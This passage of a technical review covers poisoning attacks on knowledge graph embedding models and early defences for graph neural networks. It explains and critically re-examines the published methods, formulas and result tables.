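They also designed an indirect attack, since a defender who doubts a fact will probably check the other facts about its two entities. It changes facts about a proxy, an entity some steps away from the target, and relies on training to pass the effect along the path between them. Working outwards from the target, the attacker computes how each entity on the path should shift to best support the desired shift of the entity before it. With the squared-distance score, a neighbour should move in the same direction as the head. The benefit score for a change at the proxy includes a penalty that grows with the number of facts about the entities along the path, because an entity with many facts hardly moves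 when one neighbour does.

Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 100 test facts as targets from FB15k and another 100 from WN18, the extract from WordNet. They attacked TransE, TransR and RESCAL. TransR projects entities differently for each relation, and DistMult is a simplification of RESCAL.

| MRR of the target facts | No attack | Random deletion | Direct deletion | Direct addition | Indirect deletion | Indirect addition |
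|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FB15k, changes per target* | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 60 |
| TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| *WN18, changes per target* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
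| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

In WN18, deleting one well-chosen fact per target cut the share of correct answers that RESCAL ranked in the top ten from 72% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to WN18 having far fewer facts per entity. WN18 also contains inverse relations, so the training set may include the inverse of a target fact, and deleting it may remove most of the evidence for the target.

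The other results are weaker. Random indirect deletions raised TransE's MRR in WN18 from 0.39 to 0.44, so differences of about 0.05 can arise by chance with 100 targets. Most of the indirect results lie within that range, as do the direct additions in FB15k, where TransE's MRR was 0.24 after both the attack and random additions. Zhang and colleagues argue that an indirect attack is hard to detect because the number of facts to check grows exponentially with distance from the target. In their experiments, however, the proxies were always direct neighbours of the target entity, and the attack needed up to 60 additions per target, or 6,000 in all. Computing the changes took at most 14 seconds per target on a laptop.

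### Predicting the effect without retraining

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) estimates how adding or deleting a fact will change the target's score. Its method, CRIAGE, applies mainly to models in which the score is the product of the tail's vector and a vector $\mathbf{z}$ computed from the head and the relation. In DistMult, $\mathbf{z}$ is the component-wise product of the head and relation vectors. CRIAGE considers only facts with the same tail as the target and assumes that only the tail's vector changes.

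At the end of training, the pulls of all facts on the tail's vector cancel out. A new fact $(h',r',t)$, with its own vector $\mathbf{z}'$, adds a pull of $(1-\varphi)\mathbf{z}'$, where $\varphi$ is the probability that the model already gives the new fact. The vector then moves until the loss function's resistance balances the pull. If $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the tail's vector, the target's score changes by approximately

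$$\Delta = (1-\varphi)\,\mathbf{z}^{\top}\big(H_t + \varphi(1-\varphi)\,\mathbf{z}'\mathbf{z}'^{\top}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{z}'$$

For a deletion, the sign is reversed. Suppose each vector has one component, with t = 1, z = 1 and z′ = −1. The target's score is 1, and φ is about 0.27. If $H_t$ is 2, adding the fact lowers the score to about 0.67. If many other facts constrain the tail and $H_t$ is 20, the score falls only to 0.96.

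Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the estimated effects with the true effects on two graphs small enough to retrain the model for every candidate, Nations (14 entities) and Kinship (104 entities). Ranking candidates by estimated effect gave correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the true ranking, while ranking them by the model's own scores gave correlations near zero. Influence functions, an older method that uses the second derivatives for all parameters at once, reached 0.99 on both graphs but ran out of memory when the vectors had more than about ten components.

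The formula is quick enough to try every possible deletion, but not every addition. In YAGO3-10, a graph with 123,170 entities, about 4.5 million facts could be added to each target's tail. For additions, CRIAGE instead treats $\mathbf{z}'$ as continuous and follows the gradient to the most harmful value. A second neural network, trained to recover heads and relations from such vectors, then finds a head and a relation that produce that value. On test facts, it recovered the right pair in 89.5% to 98.0% of cases.

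Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested one addition per target on DistMult and ConvE, which computes $\mathbf{z}$ with a small convolutional network. In one version they lowered the target's score. In another they raised the score of the false answer ranked just behind it, which usually did more damage because no evidence in the graph constrains a false fact's score. When they used the version with the larger estimated effect for each target, the share of YAGO3-10 test facts ranked first fell from 37% to 26.9% for DistMult and from 41.2% to 31.9% for ConvE. Random additions reduced it to 34.9% and 38.4%. The abstract reports much larger drops, of up to 50.7 percentage points, but these come from 100 facts that the model ranked first by the narrowest margins.

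Many of the added facts make no sense. To weaken the prediction that the footballer Quincy Promes was born in Amsterdam, the attack added the false fact that Amsterdam is the gender of a Polish municipality. Such additions associate the tail with the wrong type of entity, and a simple type check would reject them.

The same estimate can explain a prediction, since the prediction depends mainly on the fact whose deletion would lower its score most. Pezeshkpour and colleagues collected these facts for YAGO3-10 and looked for patterns that recurred in more than 90% of cases. Both models inferred a person's children from their spouse's children. ConvE also placed things in a country because they were located in a neighbouring one, a mistake that accuracy figures alone would not reveal.

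CRIAGE can also look for errors, on the assumption that a false fact does little to support the facts around it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted one random error next to each of 100 facts, retrained DistMult, and picked the neighbour that supported each fact least. This found 42% of the errors when both the head and the relation were random and 55% when only the head was, compared with about 20% for random guessing. The test assumed exactly one error per neighbourhood, and random errors may be easier to find than facts chosen by an attacker. Later work on filtering false facts addresses this problem.

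### Deleting the most influential fact

In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) chose which facts to change using methods that trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. The attacker ranks all facts that share an entity with the target by their influence on the model's prediction for the target, then deletes the top one. To add a fact instead, the attacker copies the most influential fact and replaces one of its entities with the most dissimilar entity in the graph. The attacker can make only one change per target.

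The simplest measure of influence is how similar a fact is to the target fact. In DistMult, omitting the final addition from the score gives a vector for each fact, and facts whose vectors are similar to the target's count as influential. The similarity measure should ignore the length of the vectors. If the target's vector is (1, 1), the dot product ranks a fact at (5, 0) above one at (1, 0.9), with values of 5 and 1.9. Cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between vectors, gives 0.71 and nearly 1, so it ranks the second fact higher.

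A second measure compares gradients: two facts are similar if training on them would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Influence functions are the most elaborate. With $\mathbf{g}$ for a fact's gradient and $H$ for the second derivatives over all parameters, the influence of a training fact $x$ on the target $z$ is

$$\phi(z,x) = \mathbf{g}(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \mathbf{g}(x)$$

Without $H^{-1}$, this is the product of the two gradients. Bhardwaj and colleagues approximated $H^{-1}$ with a procedure that takes one pass through the training data for each target.

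They attacked DistMult, TransE, ConvE and ComplEx, a version of DistMult that uses complex numbers so that the order of head and tail matters. The datasets were FB15k-237 and WN18RR, a version of WN18 without inverse relations. All targets were facts that the clean model had ranked first, so their MRR started at 1.00.

| MRR after one deletion per target | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE | Seconds (DistMult) |
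|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WN18RR* | | | | | |
| Random, anywhere in the graph | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| Random, next to the target | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Similar facts (cosine) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Similar gradients (cosine) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 9.5 |
| Influence functions | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 4,752 |
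| *FB15k-237* | | | | | |
| Random, anywhere in the graph | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.002 |
| Random, next to the target | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| Similar facts (cosine) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Similar gradients (cosine) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 141 |
| Influence functions | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 4,750 |

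Comparing facts directly took less than a tenth of a second in WN18RR and did at least as much damage to DistMult, ComplEx and TransE as influence functions, which took about 70,000 times as long. The exception was ConvE, which computes a fact's vector through several network layers. In WN18RR, the facts whose ConvE vectors were closest to the target's were poor choices. Gradients worked there and were as effective as influence functions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found that leaving out the second derivatives badly distorts the ranking of candidates in Nations, but an attacker only needs the top of the ranking to be right.

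Zhang and colleagues' attack was slightly better than the new methods on TransE but little better than chance on DistMult and ComplEx in WN18RR. CRIAGE left DistMult's MRR at 0.73 on WN18RR, and it failed on ConvE because the matrix it needed to invert had no inverse.

The FB15k-237 figures overstate the attacks' effect. Deleting 100 random facts from anywhere in the graph, out of 272,115, lowered DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.68. The choice of targets is a more likely cause of this drop than so few scattered deletions. The targets were facts that one trained model ranked first. Some of these will be near-ties, a retrained model will order some of those differently, and an MRR of 1.00 can only fall. The similarity attack lowered the MRR to 0.56, so about three quarters of that drop would probably have occurred without it. In WN18RR, random deletions left the MRR at 0.97, so the damage there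 is clearly due to the attacks.

Adding facts did much less damage than deleting them. In WN18RR, the best additions lowered the MRR by 11% to 14% for the three models other than TransE. In FB15k-237, they lowered it by at most 0.04 more than random additions did. On TransE in WN18RR, no method beat random additions next to the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that TransE relies on hierarchies in this dataset. Deleting a "has part" fact breaks the chain above the target, but adding a different parent leaves a hierarchy in place. The evidence is thin because there were only 15 targets, which were all the test facts that TransE had ranked first.

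### Promoting a decoy

A correct answer also drops in the ranking if a wrong answer overtakes it. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, built an attack on this idea. For a target $(h,r,t)$ they choose a decoy $(h,r,t')$ and try to raise its score. Adding the decoy itself would be pointless, because the filtered ranking leaves out every other fact that is already in the data. The attacker instead adds facts from which the model will infer the decoy, using one of three patterns:

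- Symmetry: add $(t',r,h)$, the decoy's mirror image.
- Inversion: add $(t',r_i,h)$, where $r_i$ acts as the inverse of $r$, as "is owned by" does for "owns".
- Composition: add $(h,r_1,e)$ and $(e,r_2,t')$, where $r_1$ followed by $r_2$ amounts to $r$.

The attacker uses the trained vectors to find suitable relations. In TransE, the vectors of two inverse relations add up to roughly zero, and the vectors of $r_1$ and $r_2$ add up to roughly the vector of $r$. DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE use multiplication instead of addition, so the product of two inverse relations should be close to 1. The attacker chooses each relation before any entities, which avoids searching through millions of combinations.

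Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the decoy: the answer ranked just below the target, the entity whose vector points furthest away from the correct one, and the entity that most violates the pattern. For the third, they convert scores to values between 0 and 1. If the added fact has the value $p$ and the decoy $q$, the rule that the first implies the second has a truth value of $pq - p + 1$. This is lowest when the added fact has a high score and the decoy a low one. For example, it is 0.28 when $p$ = 0.9 and $q$ = 0.2. In DistMult, the two facts always have the same score under the symmetry pattern, so the expression becomes $p^2 - p + 1$, which is lowest at $p$ = 0.5, and the method merely selects the decoy whose value is closest to 0.5.

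Each target gets one decoy for its head and one for its tail, so the attack adds two facts per target for symmetry and inversion and four for composition. The targets were all test facts that the clean model ranked in the top ten, which gave between 1,195 and 5,359 targets depending on the model and dataset. The table gives the best result for each pattern.

| MRR of the target facts | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
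|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WN18RR* | | | | |
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Symmetry | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Inversion | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Composition | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| *FB15k-237* | | | | |
| No attack | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Symmetry | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
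| Inversion | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Composition | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Symmetry was the best pattern for every model in both datasets, although it only tied with the older attack on TransE in WN18RR and was barely ahead of it on ComplEx in FB15k-237. It was also fast, taking 20 to 35 seconds for all targets on WN18, compared with 82 to 667 seconds for the attack of Zhang and colleagues. The slowest form of composition took up to 6,070 seconds and did less damage to three of the four models.

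For DistMult, which ignores the order of head and tail, adding the mirror image has the same effect on training as adding the decoy, but the filter doesn't remove the decoy from the ranking. ComplEx and ConvE can score the two directions differently, but according to Bhardwaj and colleagues the scores are still similar. If TransE fitted the added fact perfectly, $\mathbf{h}$ would equal $\mathbf{t}' + \mathbf{r}$, and the decoy would miss by $2\mathbf{r}$, so its score would hardly improve. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the damage to the added fact's pull on the head's vector, which worsens the target's score much as in the attack of Zhang and colleagues. The symmetry attack therefore works on TransE by a different mechanism, and not reliably. With decoys chosen by truth value, TransE's MRR on WN18RR rose from 0.36 to 0.57 instead of falling.

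Composition also backfired on TransE in WN18RR, where it raised the ranking of the targets as well as the decoys. Inversion had little chance of working in datasets without inverse relations. In WN18, which has them, it was the most harmful pattern for ComplEx, lowering the MRR from 0.99 to 0.84.

The relation does not have to be symmetric in reality. In one of Bhardwaj's examples from FB15k-237, the target is the fact that Oprah Winfrey appears in the *Time* 100 list. The attack added two facts, that the *Time* 100 appears in a list called Sarah Palin and that a television series appears in a list called Oprah Winfrey. The target fell by 1,292 places, although its two entities had 76 facts between them.

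Most targets fell much less. After the symmetry attack on ComplEx in WN18RR, 24% of the correct answers still ranked first, and the MRR was 0.56. The reciprocal ranks of the other correct answers must therefore average about 0.42, which means at least two thirds of them ranked second or third. A user who reads only the top answer would be misled, but one who reads the top ten would usually still find the right one. Deleting the most similar fact pushed targets much further down the ranking. DistMult still ranked 16% of them first, but the reciprocal ranks of the rest averaged about 0.11.

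Bhardwaj also compared the two kinds of attack, using two additions per target on ComplEx. On WN18RR, symmetry lowered the MRR from 0.89 to 0.56, while the best additions based on influential facts lowered it only to 0.75. On FB15k-237 the gap was small, 0.51 against 0.54. She attributes the difference to decoys attacking the ranking while the other method attacks the score, and suggests that an attack on both would be stronger.

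### What the attacker knows and which facts are targets

All four attacks use the victim model's trained vectors. Bhardwaj defends this white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in computer security that a system should stay safe even if its design is public. The principle justifies giving the attacker full knowledge, but it doesn't make the results a worst case, because the attackers could make only a few changes, usually next to the target, and chose them by approximation. Researchers compared an approximation with the true effect of every candidate only on Nations and Kinship, so better choices may exist for larger graphs. Attackers also turned out not to need the trained vectors, since later attacks use only the model's scores or the graph itself.

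The victim in Bhardwaj's evaluations is also unusually predictable, because the owner retrains the same model with the same settings. This isolates the effect of the changed facts. An owner who switched to another model would weaken an attack tailored to the old one, because the best fact to delete differs between models such as ConvE and DistMult.

The choice of targets also limits the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues used random test facts, which include many that the model ranks poorly even without an attack. Facts ranked first have the furthest to fall, so they overstate an attack's overall effect, and they cover only part of what a model predicts. DistMult ranked 1,109 of the 2,924 test facts in WN18RR first, and TransE only 15. The published percentages are therefore not comparable between studies. In almost all the experiments, the attacker tried to hide a true fact, as in Bhardwaj's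 example of a money launderer who wants to conceal a connection. An attacker might instead want a model to accept a false fact, such as that an ineffective treatment works. The formulas of Zhang and colleagues and of Pezeshkpour and colleagues cover this case, but neither group measured how often a chosen false fact reached the top of the ranking.

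## The first defences for graph neural networks, 2019–2021

The early attacks left traces in the graphs they altered. Metattack, for instance, mostly added links between nodes of different classes. A defender knows the classes of only a few nodes but can usually see the node features. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that links added by attacks also tend to join nodes with different features. When they ran Nettack on a paper with three links, it deleted the link to a paper with similar words and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

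Planted links can also raise the rank of the whole adjacency matrix. The rank is the number of simple patterns that add up to the matrix, and each pattern has a singular value that measures its strength. For example, if six people form two groups of three, and each person is linked to themselves and everyone else in their group, the matrix has one pattern per group, each with a singular value of 3. Adding a single link between the groups raises the rank from 2 to 4, with singular values of 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, observed the same effect in real graphs. Metattack quickly raised the rank, and deleting planted links lowered it faster than deleting original ones.

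Most early defences look for one or both of these traces. Researchers typically tested them by computing an attack against an undefended GCN or a surrogate, then training the defended model on the altered graph. The attacker didn't know about the defence and so had no reason to avoid the traces. Researchers didn't regularly test defences against adaptive attacks until later.

### Cleaning the graph before training

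Wu and colleagues began by letting a GCN learn a weight for each link along with its other parameters. They tried this on one paper in Cora that a GCN misclassified with a confidence of 0.998 after Nettack. With trainable links, the model classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912, and most links between papers without common words ended up with low weights. Since the extra parameters might make the model slower and less accurate, Wu and colleagues replaced them with a fixed rule based on the Jaccard similarity of two nodes:

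$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of words that occur in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ are the numbers of words that occur in only one of them. If one paper contains "graph", "neural", "network" and "attack" and another contains "neural", "network" and "protein", they share two of five different words, so their similarity is 0.4. The defence deletes every link between nodes with a similarity of 0 and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

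Wu and colleagues ran four attacks on 40 nodes in each of two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. Without the filter, the GCN classified at most 5% of these nodes correctly. With it, the GCN classified 60% to 78% correctly in Cora and 78% to 83% in Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graphs hardly changed (80.9% and 80.7% in Cora, 69.5% and 69.6% in Citeseer), although these averages leave out runs with unusually low accuracy.

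Wu and colleagues called the filter attack-independent because it worked against all four attacks, but those attacks targeted a GCN without a filter. A planted link needs only one shared word to pass the filter. Two papers with 20 words each and one in common have a similarity of 1/39, or about 0.026. A higher threshold would stop such links but would also delete genuine ones. In the Nettack example, the "similar" neighbour had a similarity of only 0.113. Later attackers who knew about the filter chose links that passed it, and according to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), these links joined different classes as often as those in attacks on a plain GCN. The filter also can't be used without node features, as in PolBlogs, and it would delete much of the genuine structure of a heterophilic graph whose linked nodes have dissimilar features.

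Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, used the second trace. They found that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values of a graph, so they kept only the $r$ largest and rebuilt the matrix from them:

$$A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, \mathbf{u}_i \mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$$

In the example of the six people, keeping two singular values reduces the planted link's weight from 1 to 0.56, while the links within the groups keep weights of at least 0.97. The matrix also gains small non-zero entries between people who were never linked. In a large network these entries fill the matrix, which then takes far more memory than a list of links.

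To choose $r$, Entezari and colleagues considered the planted changes as a matrix of their own. If an attacker makes $n$ changes to the links of one node, the largest singular value of that matrix is $\sqrt{n}$. With Nettack's usual budget of the target's degree $d$ plus two, the attack should fall below the cut-off if

$$\sigma_r > \sqrt{d+2}$$

They kept ten singular values and estimated that fewer than 0.4% of the nodes in each network had too many links to meet this condition. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the attack disappears, because the attack's patterns mix with those of the original graph. The planted link between the two groups still keeps more than half its weight, even though its singular value on its own is 1, well below 3.

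Entezari and colleagues were unusual in also attacking their own defence. Their attack, LowBlow, starts from Nettack's changes and replaces the strongest patterns in those changes with strong patterns from the graph itself, so that a low-rank approximation will retain the changes.

| Target nodes classified correctly (%) | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no attack | 83 | 82 | 90 |
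| GCN, Nettack | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| GCN, LowBlow | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Rank 10, no attack | 80 | 76 | 84 |
| Rank 10, Nettack | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| Rank 10, LowBlow | 31 | 35 | 38 |

The defence lowers accuracy on clean graphs by 3 to 6 percentage points. It recovers much of the accuracy lost to Nettack, but the defended model is still 16 to 22 points less accurate on attacked graphs than on clean ones. The LowBlow attack roughly halves the defended model's accuracy.

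LowBlow failed the test on node degrees that Nettack has to pass. When Entezari and colleagues kept only the changes that passed, the attack again affected mainly the small singular values, and they concluded that unnoticeable attacks are necessarily high-rank. That conclusion depends on the degree test, which misses many kinds of change. LowBlow is also an imperfect model of an attacker because its formula generally produces fractional link weights instead of whole links. In principle, an attacker can lower the rank by linking everyone in one three-person group to everyone in the other, which turns the matrix into a single pattern and erases the distinction between the groups.

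### Learning a cleaner graph along with the model

Jin and colleagues argued that cleaning the graph once, before training, was too simple to undo a complex attack on the whole network. Their method, Pro-GNN, learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ and the model's weights $\theta$ together by minimising

$$\lVert A-S\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert S\rVert_1 + \beta\lVert S\rVert_* + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}(\theta,S) + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X)$$

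Here $A$ is the poisoned matrix, and α, β, γ and λ set the importance of the terms.

- $\lVert A-S\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. It keeps $S$ close to the poisoned graph, on the assumption that the attacker changed only a few links.
- $\lVert S\rVert_1$ adds up all link weights and so favours a graph with few links.
- $\lVert S\rVert_*$ adds up the singular values and favours a low rank.
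- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}$ is the model's classification error on the labelled nodes.
- The last term, in which $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian matrix of $S$, equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{ij} S_{ij}\lVert \mathbf{x}_i/\sqrt{d_i}-\mathbf{x}_j/\sqrt{d_j}\rVert^2$. It is large when $S$ gives weight to links between nodes with different features.

Training starts with $S = A$. In each round, the algorithm first updates $S$ with a gradient step on the three terms that have a gradient everywhere. It then subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value of $S$ and sets any negative result to zero. For example, subtracting 0.75 from the values 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59 leaves 2.66, 1.98, 0 and 0. The algorithm treats the individual entries of $S$ in the same way to keep the graph sparse, then makes the matrix symmetric and limits its entries to the range from 0 to 1. Finally, it takes several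 ordinary training steps for $\theta$ before the next round.

The tests of Pro-GNN also covered both cleaning methods and RGCN, a defence that gives uncertain nodes less weight. The attack was Metattack.

| Accuracy (%) | Links changed | GCN | RGCN | Jaccard | Low rank | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 83.5 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| | 5% | 76.6 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
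| | 25% | 47.5 | 50.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 69.7 |
| Citeseer | 0% | 72.0 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| | 25% | 56.9 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 57.2 | 69.0 |
| Pubmed | 0% | 87.2 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| | 25% | 75.5 | 68.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.8 |
| PolBlogs | 0% | 95.7 | 95.2 | – | 95.3 | 93.2 |
| | 5% | 73.1 | 74.3 | – | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| | 25% | 49.2 | 56.0 | – | 48.7 | 63.2 |

Jin and colleagues also trained a model that ignored all links. Its accuracy was 62.1% on Cora, 63.8% on Citeseer and 84.1% on Pubmed. After Metattack had changed 25% of the links, Pro-GNN was the only one of the four defences in the table to beat these figures, so a defender using any of the other three would have done better to discard the graph.

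The terms responsible for Pro-GNN's gains vary with the attack budget. With 5% of the links in Cora changed, a version without the feature term reached 82.8% accuracy, slightly more than the full method. At 25% it reached only 56.5%, against 69.7% for the full method. Most of the improvement over a plain GCN under a heavy attack therefore depends on planted links joining nodes with different features, and an attacker could instead choose nodes of another class with similar features. The feature term would also penalise genuine links in a heterophilic graph. PolBlogs has no features, so its figures are for the version without this term. That version lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on the clean graph.

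Jin and colleagues also tested Pro-GNN against Nettack, with one to five changes per target. With five changes per target on Citeseer, Pro-GNN beat the GCN by 23 points and the other defences by 11. However, all targets had more than ten links, and such nodes are the hardest to attack.

The method takes a lot of computation because $S$ has an entry for every pair of nodes, about 389 million in Pubmed, and each round requires the singular values of the whole matrix.

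### Weighting neighbours while the model runs

A defence can also leave the graph as it is and reduce the influence of suspicious neighbours inside the model. RGCN, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, introduced in 2019, describes each node by a bell curve for each feature instead of a single number. The mean μ takes the place of the usual value, and the variance σ expresses how uncertain it is. The idea is that an attack will show up as a large variance, which then reduces the node's influence on others. For a node $i$, with the sums running over the node itself and its neighbours, one layer computes

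$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_i' = \rho\Big(\sum_j \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_j\odot\boldsymbol{\alpha}_j}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}\,W_\mu\Big), \qquad \boldsymbol{\sigma}_i' = \rho\Big(\sum_j \frac{\boldsymbol{\sigma}_j\odot\boldsymbol{\alpha}_j\odot\boldsymbol{\alpha}_j}{d_id_j}\,W_\sigma\Big), \qquad \boldsymbol{\alpha}_j = e^{-\gamma\boldsymbol{\sigma}_j}$$

where ⊙ multiplies component by component and ρ is a non-linear function. With γ = 1, a neighbour with a variance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.90, and one with a variance of 2 gets 0.14. In the last layer the model draws a random value from each node's bell curve and predicts the class from it. During training, an additional penalty keeps the first layer's curves close to a standard bell curve.

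The weight $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_j$ depends only on the neighbour and is the same for all its links. The formula for the variance doesn't contain the means, so two neighbours that indicate opposite classes do not by themselves make a node more uncertain. An attacker can therefore use ordinary, low-variance nodes of another class. Zhu and colleagues reported that RGCN consistently beat two undefended models under three attacks (random additions, RL-S2V and Nettack). In tests by Jin and colleagues, it was at most 7 to 9 points better than a GCN under Metattack, and on Pubmed it was worse.

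GNNGuard compares the two ends of each link. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, compute the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between the current vectors of a node $u$ and its neighbour $v$ in every layer. They then divide the weights among the node and its neighbours:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

$N$ is the number of neighbours whose similarity isn't zero. Suppose a node has two genuine neighbours with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 and a planted one with 0.1. The node itself gets a weight of 0.25 and the neighbours get 0.45, 0.225 and 0.075, while a plain average would give each of the four 0.25. A small trained function then looks at the weight of the link from both ends and removes the link if the result is below a threshold. Because removing many links at once can make training unstable, each layer also keeps part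 of the previous layer's weights:

$$\omega^{k}_{uv} = \beta\,\omega^{k-1}_{uv} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}^{k}_{uv}$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ is the weight after the removals and β is learned. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of links.

Zhang and Zitnik attacked 40 targets per graph with Nettack and allowed up to as many changes to each target as it had links. The graphs were two citation networks, a larger network of computer-science papers called ogbn-arxiv, and a network of interacting proteins.

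| Targets classified correctly by a GCN (%) | Cora | Citeseer | ogbn-arxiv | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.0 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| RGCN | 21.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| Low rank | 47.5 | 61.5 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| Jaccard | 52.5 | 43.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| GNNGuard | 70.5 | 72.0 | 42.5 | 43.0 |

GNNGuard was the best defence in all four networks. Zhang and Zitnik's figures do not establish their claim that it restores accuracy to a level comparable to that without an attack. They chose only targets that were classified correctly beforehand, so accuracy on those targets would have started near 100%. The clean accuracies they give, 67% to 83%, are therefore probably for all test nodes. Even by their own comparison, the GCN with GNNGuard recovered only about half of the lost accuracy in the protein network and less in ogbn-arxiv.

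Removing links contributed more to GNNGuard's defence than remembering earlier weights. On ogbn-arxiv, the defended GCN scored 35.0% without the removals and 40.5% without the memory. Against Metattack on Cora, GNNGuard helped more as the attack changed more links. With 5% of the links changed, accuracy was 77.6% with GNNGuard and 77.1% without it. With 25% changed, it was 72.9% with GNNGuard and 53.1% without it. On clean graphs, Zhang and Zitnik found that accuracy was comparable with and without the defence. Ngo and colleagues later found that GNNGuard also helps against very small attacks. On Cora, attacks that made one change per target and did not take the defence into account succeeded 7% to 10% of the time, less than half as often as against a plain GCN.

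GNNGuard shares the Jaccard filter's assumption, which an attacker can exploit by linking a target to nodes of another class whose features resemble its own. Adaptive attacks on GNNGuard later did this. A planted link that survives the first layer may also look more plausible in the next, because exchanging information tends to make the two nodes it connects more alike.

For heterophilic graphs, Zhang and Zitnik replaced the cosine of the node vectors with a measure of structural similarity, based on counts of small patterns, such as triangles, around each node. They tested it on artificial networks of 1,000 nodes, made of rings with house-shaped attachments, in which a node's class was its position in the structure. Nettack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5%, and GNNGuard raised it to 71.5%. The low-rank filter, which doesn't use features, reached 59.5%. The defender knew that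 structural position determined the class in these networks, but in a real heterophilic network would first have to find out what genuine neighbours have in common.

### Replacing the mean

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, avoided assumptions about how planted links look. They started from the step in which a network combines the neighbours' vectors, usually by taking a weighted mean or sum. Suppose a node and its neighbours have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. One planted neighbour with the value 100 moves the mean to 22, and one with the value 1,000 moves it to 202. An attacker could move the mean as far as they like by choosing an extreme enough neighbour.

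The medoid is the input with the smallest total distance to all the others. With the planted value of 100, the totals for the five inputs are 105, 102, 101, 102 and 390, so the medoid is 3. It is still 3 if the planted value is 1,000. But a medoid discards all inputs except one, and a network can't easily learn through such an abrupt choice. Geisler and colleagues therefore use a weighted average, the soft medoid, in which central inputs count most:

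$$t(\mathbf{X}) = \sum_i s_i\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j\lVert\mathbf{x}_j-\mathbf{x}_i\rVert\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j\lVert\mathbf{x}_j-\mathbf{x}_q\rVert\big)}$$

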